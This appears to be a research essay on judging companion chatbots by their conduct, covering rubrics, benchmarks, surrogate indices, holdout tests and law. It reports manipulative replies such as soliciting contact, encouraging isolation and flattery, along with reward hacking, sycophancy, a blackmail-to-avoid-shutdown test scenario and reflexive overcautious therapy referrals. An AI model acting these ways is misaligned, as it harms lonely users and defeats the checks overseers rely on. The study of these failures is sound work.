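Following up with people who have left an app takes months, and the company may have replaced its chatbot by then. The company could instead judge the chatbot's behavior. Someone writes down how a good friend, adviser or clinician would treat a person like Dana, and a grader scores each reply against that standard. The grader is usually another language model, because the company needs to score millions of replies, too many for people to read.

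### Two written standards

Anthropic's written standard for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship adds to their lives, not out of compulsion. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

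This makes Dana's endorsement part of the target without surveying her. The model has to predict what she would say on Friday about Tuesday's conversation.

Askell and colleagues also warn against lecturing, condescension and needless caveats, and they generally prefer explained principles to rigid rules. In their example, a model learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might generalize this to a view of itself as a system that puts protecting itself ahead of the user's needs, and behave that way in other situations.

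Businesses that build products on Claude can give it a persona, but under its constitution, Claude must not manipulate users against their interests, even if the business instructs it to. This would rule out pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye.

Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to generate examples and to rank responses. According to Fortune (2026), Claude also critiques and revises its own replies using the written principles.

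OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a narrower standard for emotional reliance, which separates healthy engagement from worrying signs such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships or obligations. More than 170 clinicians helped with this and related mental health work, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's replies.

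### Scoring a reply to Dana

Suppose Dana tells a chatbot that an old friend has invited her to dinner on Saturday, but she would rather stay in and talk to it. The chatbot drafts three replies. The clingy one is "I'd love that. Nobody gets you like I do." The guarded one is "I'm an AI and can't replace human connection. Please consider seeing a therapist." The friendly one is "Staying in does sound easier after your week. But you told me you missed her. What's putting you off?"

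A grader scores each reply from 0 to 2 on five criteria. The rubric and scores are invented, but the criteria resemble published ones.

| Criterion | Clingy | Guarded | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to what Dana said | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes no false claims about itself | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not set itself above people | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Supports her friendships | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Does not prolong the chat for its own sake | 0 | 2 | 1 |
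| Total | 1 | 7 | 9 |

The friendly reply loses a point because its closing question invites another message.

One common form of reinforcement learning compares each draft's score with the average score, here 5.7. Training makes the friendly reply more likely and the clingy one less likely. At first it also makes the guarded reply slightly more likely, because its score of 7 is above average. Once the chatbot stops producing clingy drafts, the average rises to 8, and training makes the guarded reply less likely too.

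If the company left out the first criterion, the guarded and friendly replies would both score 7. A rubric made up mostly of prohibitions therefore does little to reward friendly replies.

A company can also use such scores to choose among draft replies after training, as Chai Research did with engagement. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that scores candidate replies for the risk of dependency and coercion, among other things, and picks the best. Only one person rated examples in its human evaluation, and only 24 of them, so the paper shows little more than that the method is feasible.

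Real replies can be harder to score than Dana's three. OpenAI publishes a sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The chatbot says it is "really glad" the user enjoys their talks, explains that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. OpenAI presents this as a way of encouraging human connection. But *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behavior, classes a chatbot's expressions of emotion as reinforcing an illusion of sentience, and follow-up questions that go beyond the user's need for information as a retention strategy. The closing question may still be the most useful part of the reply, because an answer such as "my friends always interrupt" or "I'm afraid of being judged" would identify a problem the user could work on.

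### The case for scoring conduct

A grader can score a reply within seconds of the chatbot writing it. Like a thumbs-up, the score applies to that one reply, which makes it easy to train on.

Conduct scores also need not reward dependence, because they don't measure whether Dana returns tomorrow. A grader that reads her conversations may also distinguish enjoyment from dependence, which usage data can't. Sharma and colleagues told their grading model that long conversations, frequent sessions and sharing vulnerable things were not in themselves evidence of dependence. They told it to look instead for explicit statements, such as a user saying they had tried to manage without the AI and couldn't. By that rubric, Dana's hour a night is evidence neither for nor against dependence. However, the grader will miss a dependent user who never mentions it.

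Another advantage is that the grader has no relationship with the chatbot. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a relationship with an AI changes both what people want and how they judge what they get. Their term "socioaffective alignment" means aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other. The corresponding failure is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to win short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it. A grader who only reads the transcript has a better chance of noticing it than a user who has grown fond of the chatbot.

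Professions have long judged conduct against written standards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. A therapist who kept seeing such clients for the fees would break that rule even if every client was satisfied. The comparison with chatbots has limits, since psychologists can lose their licenses, while the company that writes a chatbot's standard usually also decides whether the chatbot has met it.

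### How models score

Recent benchmarks suggest that models are much better at giving support than at keeping to the role of an AI while giving it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In conversations of up to six turns, one language model played a user who kept pressing the chatbot to misbehave, and another judged whether the chatbot did. The table gives results for some behaviors relevant to relationships.

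| Behavior | Conversations in which models met the standard |
|---|---|
| Addresses underlying needs constructively | 98.3% |
| Coaches users to set boundaries and confide in trusted people | 93.3% |
| Avoids excessive flattery | 36.7% |
| Avoids encouraging isolation | 23.3% |
| Avoids pet names | 13.3% |
| Avoids soliciting further contact | 1.7% |

In one conversation, the simulated user felt unheard because a sister had given unwanted advice about the user's stress at work. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user pushed the comparison further, it offered "100% focus" and called itself a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

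These were stress tests, so the failure rates don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The lowest figure is about one success in 60 conversations, so the criterion may also penalize friendly endings that few people would object to. Outside experts thought only 20 of the 33 sets of examples they assessed were adequate tests of the target behavior.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations of 20 turns and scored 28 models on ten abilities, such as recognizing emotions, tolerating uncertainty and challenging people when they need it. The simulated users confide more when the chatbot earns their trust and withdraw when it judges, lectures or rushes them. One of them is dreading her wedding, and she closes up if the chatbot warmly assures her that her fear is normal and the couple will be very happy. The most common failure was substituting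 warmth for real support.

Three models tuned for role-play ranked near the bottom. GPT-4o came 27th of 28 in both English and Chinese, although many of its users had protested when OpenAI retired it. Either those users were attached to a poor companion, or the rubric misses something they valued. Liu and colleagues can't tell which, because they did not compare their scores with human judgments or with what happened to real users.

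On OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the standard 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the August version. OpenAI uses grading models to score this test and has since made it part of its routine checks before a release. On ImpactBench, Claude Sonnet 5 led with 59.7 percent at avoiding the 12 harms the benchmark associates with emotional dependence, so every OpenAI model scored below 60 percent. The two tests use different conversations, and OpenAI looks for unhealthy attachment while ImpactBench also penalizes pet names and shared memories. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse, and a conduct score is hard to interpret without reading the standard behind it.

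### Whether the training carries over

Tests cannot cover every conversation a lonely person might have, so the training has to work in situations it did not include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in dilemmas very similar to these reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the reasons for the good behavior, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

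A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, although in these a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit than models trained on near copies of the test. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

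Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that a written standard can change what a model learns from examples. Models first trained on documents discussing different standards could end up with different values after identical further training.

Training on near copies of a test can also make the test's results misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas.

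None of this work tested companionship, but it suggests that a company should not train a chatbot on a few hundred scripted conversations with lonely users and then trust its score on similar ones. The chatbot might respond well to a user who says she is lonely but mishandle Dana when she mentions her sister while asking for a recipe. A company should train on the reasons for good conduct and test on kinds of conversation left out of training. It should also test the chatbot with the instructions a companion app would give it. Rumage (2025) reports that in another benchmark, HumaneBench, most chatbots protected users' wellbeing by default but were easy to steer into manipulative replies.

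### Pleasing the grader

A model trained on a grader's scores may learn to score well without meeting the standard. Meta's character model learned to exploit errors in its reward model, and the same can happen with a grading model, which makes mistakes even with a good rubric.

Because such a grader gives points for supporting friendships, a companion model trained on its scores could learn to mention the user's friends in every reply. Dana would find this tiresome, and it wouldn't help her friendships. But this training is less likely to teach the model what makes Dana in particular come back, so the model's faults are more likely to be the same for everyone and therefore easier to notice.

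Companies can reduce the problem by testing with graders they did not use in training. They should choose graders from several developers, because Liu and colleagues found that grading models scored models from their own company 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a 10-point scale. Clinicians can also check a sample by hand. Clinicians who did this for OpenAI found that a newer model gave 42 percent fewer undesired replies about emotional reliance than GPT-4o. That improvement is smaller than the automated scores might suggest, but the two figures are based on different conversations and comparisons with different earlier models.

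Human graders disagree too. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time if half of the replies were undesirable. On four ImpactBench criteria, pairs of experts agreed 44 to 73 percent of the time. Better grading models can't remove this disagreement, because part of it comes from the standards themselves.

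### When good conduct does not help

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass a test of supporting people's independence without anyone becoming more independent. In the trial with new university students, for example, the chatbot Sam expressed more empathy than the students' human partners, so it would have scored higher on a rubric that rewarded empathy. But only the human partners reduced the students' loneliness.

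Conduct that looks bad may also do little harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analyzed 114 real conversations from Character.AI and Replika for 14 signs relevant to emotional overreliance. Such signs appeared in 63 percent of the conversations but in only about 10 percent of users' messages. Language models could detect 12 of the 14 satisfactorily. Harm in the relationship was much less common than the signs and did not correspond neatly to any one of them, so a company that trained its chatbot to prevent all 14 might prevent little harm.

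Other professions face this problem too. Doctors treat some patients correctly and lose them anyway, and judging doctors only by survival would punish those who take the sickest patients. But medicine can use trials to correct its standards. Suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack was accepted practice until the CAST trial found that some of the drugs used increased deaths. Companion chatbots have had few such trials, so their standards rest mostly on expert opinion and on research about human relationships.

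*Position* (2026) proposes following up with consenting users days or weeks later, first to evaluate models and then, if the measures prove valid, to train them. The paper also calls for tests that separate empathy for a person from agreement with their beliefs. A written standard can make this distinction before any outcome data are available. A company could use follow-ups to revise its rubric one criterion at a time. For example, if users of a version that never asks closing questions turn out no better off, the company could drop the criterion against them.

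### Whose standard

People disagree about what makes a good companion. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues identify three dilemmas that a single user can face: between present wants and long-term growth, between accepting an AI's influence and making one's own choices, and between time with an AI and time with people. Anyone writing a standard has to take a position on each. OpenAI's sample reply tells the user that they deserve connection with others too, which may comfort a shy student but annoy a man who prefers solitude after careful thought.

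Experts at the Stanford workshop that Linthicum describes also disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. Cultures differ too, for example in how much they expect a grown daughter to defer to her parents, so a chatbot that applied one view everywhere would give many people bad advice.

Liu and colleagues ran their benchmark in Chinese and English, with personas adapted to each culture, and the models ranked almost identically in both (a correlation of 0.95). The ranking is therefore stable across the two versions, but both are based on the same psychological theories, so the result doesn't show that people in China and America want the same things from a companion.

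Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, object that Anthropic leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend anchoring them in human rights law. That would give outsiders a firmer standard to hold the company to, though human rights law offers little guidance on whether a chatbot should use pet names. Askell and colleagues appeal instead to broad agreement that flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation are corrosive and that moralizing is disrespectful. This seems enough to condemn the clingy reply to Dana, but it doesn't determine how hard the chatbot should encourage her to go to dinner. A company could reasonably let users choose that.

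### Conduct standards in law

Legislators have also started to write standards. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, a definition that could include general assistants. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

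New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and a notice that the user is not talking to a human, given at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

A company could comply with both laws and still choose every release by how often users return. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

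Other proposals deal with engagement more directly. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, requires operators to take measures to protect minors from a list of manipulative techniques, including prompting users to return for emotional support and feigning distress when they try to leave. China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would forbid companies from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

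Washington's approach is easier to enforce because a regulator can find a feigned plea by reading the chatbot's replies. The Chinese draft comes closer to regulating what the chatbot is optimized for, but a regulator would need to see a company's reward models and the metrics it uses to decide what to launch to prove that it had designed for dependence.

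## Combining signals in training and testing

A company can use a signal as a reward to score individual replies during training. It can also use the signal as a selection criterion to choose which finished version people get, or as an alarm to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead.

### Which signal suits which job

A reward has to arrive quickly and apply to a single reply, because training needs very many scores. It also has to be hard to game, since reinforcement learning tends to exploit flaws in the score. Selecting among versions puts less optimization pressure on a signal, and the company can wait weeks for answers and average out errors over thousands of people. An alarm can be cruder still, because it only has to separate acceptable versions from unacceptable ones.

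| Signal | As a reward | As a selection criterion | As an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | No, it can reward dependence | Only to drop versions that hardly anyone uses | Visits become longer but rarer |
| Approval | A small weight, to correct mistakes | Weak evidence | Ratings and flattery rise together |
| Endorsement | Only through a predictor, which adds error | Yes | It falls after several weeks |
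| Wellbeing scores | No, too slow and noisy | Yes, in a large test | Vulnerable groups get worse |
| Program completion | No, the company can shorten the course | Recovery by a fixed date is better | More people leave because they feel too ill |
| Conduct scores | Yes | To screen versions before users see them | Yes, with new graders and conversations |

Conduct scores make the best reward because they are fast and don't depend on whether Dana returns. The company still needs endorsement and wellbeing surveys to find out whether its written standard helps anyone.

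Combining all the signals into one weighted score, though simpler, would let a large enough gain on one signal make up for a loss on another, as approval may have done in the GPT-4o update. An alarm prevents this, but only if the company has one for the problem that arises. By OpenAI's account of that update, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while the company used tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress. It has since widened its tests. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies.

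A test meant to warn of harm loses its value if a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose each harmful version independently has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The company is then using the test to select a model, so it needs a new test that it hasn't used to adjust the model.

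### Long-run holdouts

Most tests end before slow effects appear. A long-run holdout is a randomly chosen group that a company keeps on an older version, or off the product, for months or years while everyone else gets the new version.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that long-run effects rarely go in the opposite direction from short-run ones. The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. Facebook, for example, gave a random group a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other poor content. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but up after three months.

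Flattery and pleas to stay are also matters of quality, so companion models may be among the exceptions. But the platforms measured activity, so a company that cared about wellbeing would also have to survey both groups about their lives.

Holdouts have other weaknesses. The main version keeps changing, so after a year the comparison covers many updates and can't show which one helped. Short tests over-represent heavy users, since someone who opens the app once a month may not appear in a seven-day test.

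### The surrogate index

A company that can't wait a year for each result can try to predict it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measures into one estimate of a late outcome. The method needs two sets of data:

1. In older data, which include both the early measures and the late outcome, researchers fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures. The prediction is the surrogate index.
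2. In a new experiment, they measure only the early outcomes and calculate each person's index.
3. The difference in the average index between the two groups is the estimated late effect.

If the model is linear, this amounts to

estimated late effect = b₁ × (effect on measure 1) + b₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

where each b is the weight that the older data give to that measure. Suppose the late outcome is wellbeing after a year, and the early measures are endorsement after a week (with a weight of 0.3) and time with friends in the first month (0.2). If a new version raises endorsement by 0.10 standard deviations and lowers time with friends by 0.05, the estimated effect on wellbeing is 0.03 − 0.01, or 0.02 standard deviations.

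The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that nothing else explains the difference between the groups in the experiment, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy is Prentice's requirement that the early measures capture the new version's entire effect on the late outcome. Comparability means that people with the same early measures and background have the same expected late outcome in the older data as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call these assumptions strong, and prove that it is impossible to tell from the two sets of data alone whether they hold.

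The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job training program with nine years of records. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's long-term effect on employment, and the standard error was 35 percent smaller than with the full nine years of data. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions from an index based on 14 days of Netflix data with those from results measured at 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time, but the index missed at least a fifth of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching.

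Nobody had redesigned the job training program to raise its index, and optimizing an index can break the assumptions that made it accurate. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. If past ads were informative, people who clicked on them probably bought more, so clicks predicted sales. But a clickbait ad raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar risk with return visits. A company might learn that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days, which could raise activity on day 7 without raising it on day 60.

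A chatbot trained on the index in the earlier example might learn to coach people just before the survey. If that raised endorsement by 0.30 standard deviations and changed nothing else, the index would predict a wellbeing gain of 0.09 when the real gain was zero. The real effect could also be a loss, which is known as the surrogate paradox. Using more early measures helps because the chatbot would have to distort them all, but it could still game each one.

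The surrogacy assumption is doubtful for companion chatbots even if nobody optimizes the index. People keep talking to the chatbot after the early survey, so it keeps affecting them in ways the early measures can't have captured.

A company should therefore check the index against real outcomes after each round of training or selection. To do this, it would keep some users on the old version for the full year, compare the actual difference in wellbeing with the predicted one, and refit the index if they don't match. A company that releases a new version every two months will have released five more before it gets the first result. This delay is a good reason to use the index only to choose between versions, not as a reward, and to make large changes less often.

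### Versions A, B and C

Even with perfect measurements, a company has to decide which ones count. Suppose it randomly assigns new users to one of three versions of a companion model, or to a waiting list that serves as the holdout. After six months it has these invented results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return after 30 days | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| Thumbs-up share of ratings | 91% | 88% | 84% |
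| Later endorsement | 61% | 70% | 68% |
| Wellbeing compared with holdout | −0.04 SD | +0.03 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Wellbeing of the most isolated tenth compared with holdout | −0.20 SD | −0.08 SD | +0.02 SD |

A does best on engagement and approval but leaves its users worse off than people on the waiting list. B does best on endorsement and average wellbeing. Only C satisfies a rule against harming the most isolated users.

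B's average gain of 0.03 standard deviations combines a loss of 0.08 for the isolated tenth of its users with a gain of (0.03 + 0.1 × 0.08) / 0.9, or about 0.042, for the rest. With C, everyone gains 0.02. Compared with B, C therefore leaves most users about 0.022 worse off and the isolated tenth 0.10 better off. A company that gave a change in wellbeing more than twice as much weight for isolated users as for others would choose C even without a rule.

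B's advantage is also much harder to establish. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting the average 0.01 difference between B and C takes 157,000 people per group, or about 80,000 with baseline scores. Detecting the 0.10 difference among isolated users takes about 800 of them per group with baseline scores.

If the rule blocks only versions that have been proved harmful, almost any version will pass when the survey is small. With 200 isolated people per group and baseline scores, the margin of error is about 0.14, so B's true effect could be anywhere from −0.22 to +0.06, and B would pass. A better rule blocks a version unless the test rules out a loss of more than, say, 0.05. With 3,200 isolated people per group, the margin shrinks to about 0.035, so C passes and B fails. Under this rule, a company that surveys too few people is less likely to be allowed to launch.

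The company should also define the isolated group before the test, using questions about contact with friends and family. Otherwise it could mistake a chance result in some subgroup for a real effect.

Real benchmarks show similar disagreements. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that their ranking of ten models changed with the weights they chose. The models differed by 38.6 percentage points in avoiding harmful behavior but by only 15.9 points in showing helpful behavior, so the weight on avoiding harm strongly affects the ranking.

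### The paternalism objection

Suppose Dana has used A and likes it, and the company replaces it with C. She could argue as follows:

1. Adults may choose things that are bad for them.
2. Using A is such a choice.
3. Withholding A for her own good overrules that choice.
4. A company has no standing to overrule it.

The first premise is hard to deny, since adults may drink, climb dangerous mountains and stay in bad relationships. Companies have used it in disputes. When OpenAI's staff debated in 2020 whether to let Replika use its technology, some argued that adults should be able to do what they wanted, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Mark Zuckerberg testified that removing beauty filters from Instagram completely would have been too "paternalistic", as Fortune (2026) reports. But 18 experts convened by Meta had warned that the filters could harm teenage girls, so a premise about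 adults doesn't settle whether to remove them.

The second premise is weaker. People in an A/B test don't know that the other versions exist, so a return rate of 42 percent doesn't mean they chose A over B. A chatbot can also affect people's ability to choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence, but raises the concern that companion models may weaken it by creating emotional dependence. Still, some users know what they are choosing. Many of those who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o had tried its successors and wanted the old model back.

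The third premise leaves out the influence that every default has on people. A company has to release some version, and one selected for return visits influences Dana as much as one selected for her wellbeing. OpenAI already sets different defaults for different users. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that the version for teenagers is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan sees this as an admission that OpenAI could protect adults and chooses not to. A defender would reply that adults have a stronger claim than teenagers to decide for themselves.

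If a company has no standing to steer Dana toward her friends because it isn't her doctor or her mother, it also has no standing to steer her toward longer conversations. It is also responsible for its own conduct. A company that stops its companion from pleading with Dana when she says goodbye hasn't overruled her, just as a bartender who waits to be asked before refilling a glass hasn't overruled the customer. The objection about standing is much stronger against locking Dana out at midnight or taking away a companion she has relied on for a year.

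The charge of paternalism also doesn't quite fit the choice between B and C. Most users would do slightly better with B, and the company would be withholding it to protect other people. Those users might call that unfair.

### Letting users choose the target

A company can answer much of the objection by asking people what they want the chatbot to help with. Dana might choose "keep me company", "help me see my friends more" or "help me get to bed by eleven". The company would then judge the chatbot by the goal each group of users chose. Someone who wanted only companionship wouldn't get reminders about dinner invitations.

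This goes further than existing settings. OpenAI acknowledges that "a single default can't capture every preference", and ChatGPT users can pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". These options only change the model's style, so a user who picks "friendly" may still get a model that the company selected because it brings people back.

At midnight, Dana may want to cancel the limit she set that afternoon. A chatbot could wait until the next day to loosen such a goal, as with the phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested, but it should immediately obey a request to stop.

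Even when users can choose, many never open the settings, so the default still matters. Others will choose a chatbot that always agrees with them, and using it may make them want agreement more. A company could therefore let users choose the goal and the degree of warmth, but keep the ban on manipulation for everyone. It could also offer isolated users version C and explain why. Giving it to them secretly would be more paternalistic, and would require the company to know which users are isolated.

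### Cost, privacy and commercial pressure

The test of A, B and C would need 3,200 isolated people in each of the four groups, or 12,800 in total, and the company would have to screen 128,000 new users to find them. Paying these 12,800 people $20 each for their answers would cost $256,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford that, but a small app can't. Maintaining old versions also takes engineers' time. Sigerson and colleagues report that large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so only a few can last six months.

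Answers about loneliness and depression are health data, and a leak that tied them to intimate conversations could do great harm. To select versions and trigger alarms, an outside group could survey a random sample of consenting users, keep the individual answers, and give the company only averages for each version. Training on wellbeing is more intrusive, because it requires linking each person's answers to their conversations.

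Tests with simulated users can flag poor conduct by a model, but they reveal even less about wellbeing, because simulated users have none to measure. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between simulated people in crisis and 77 model variants. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about real use to make the simulations realistic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with roleplay about suicide.

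Protecting a particular person requires more access. OpenAI's Japanese-language announcement *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative. OpenAI may notify that person if automated systems and trained reviewers find signs that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises serious safety concerns. Asking adults to opt in respects their choice, but the people who most need the feature may be the least likely to have someone to name.

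Commercial pressure may be the hardest obstacle. In the example, choosing C over A means 29 percent fewer users return after 30 days. Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms at their workshop gave substantial weight to content quality, even though this reduced engagement in the short run. But participants generally believed that quality increased retention later, and platforms also had to satisfy advertisers and regulators. A company whose companion model helps people make friends may never regain the lost visits.

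OpenAI's record is mixed. It withdrew the sycophantic update and later retired GPT-4o despite protests from the model's fans. Yet *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. Relying on that feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it had also raised daily use by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects. OpenAI was still under pressure the following spring, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) described missed targets and a continuing problem with subscribers leaving.

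Meta's case shows how hard it is to tell from outside what a company is optimizing for. According to Fortune, Zuckerberg said in a deposition that Meta had focused on "other metrics" for most of the last ten years. But a lawyer suing the company produced a 2022 document projecting that average time on Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that these "milestones" were expectations, not goals, according to KQ2, a local news station.

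A company could make its intentions easier to check by writing down, before each test, how it will choose between versions and which results will raise an alarm, then publishing the results, including those for versions it rejected. Outsiders could best judge OpenAI's promise to block badly behaved models if the company disclosed a version it had refused to release even though users preferred it and returned to it more often.
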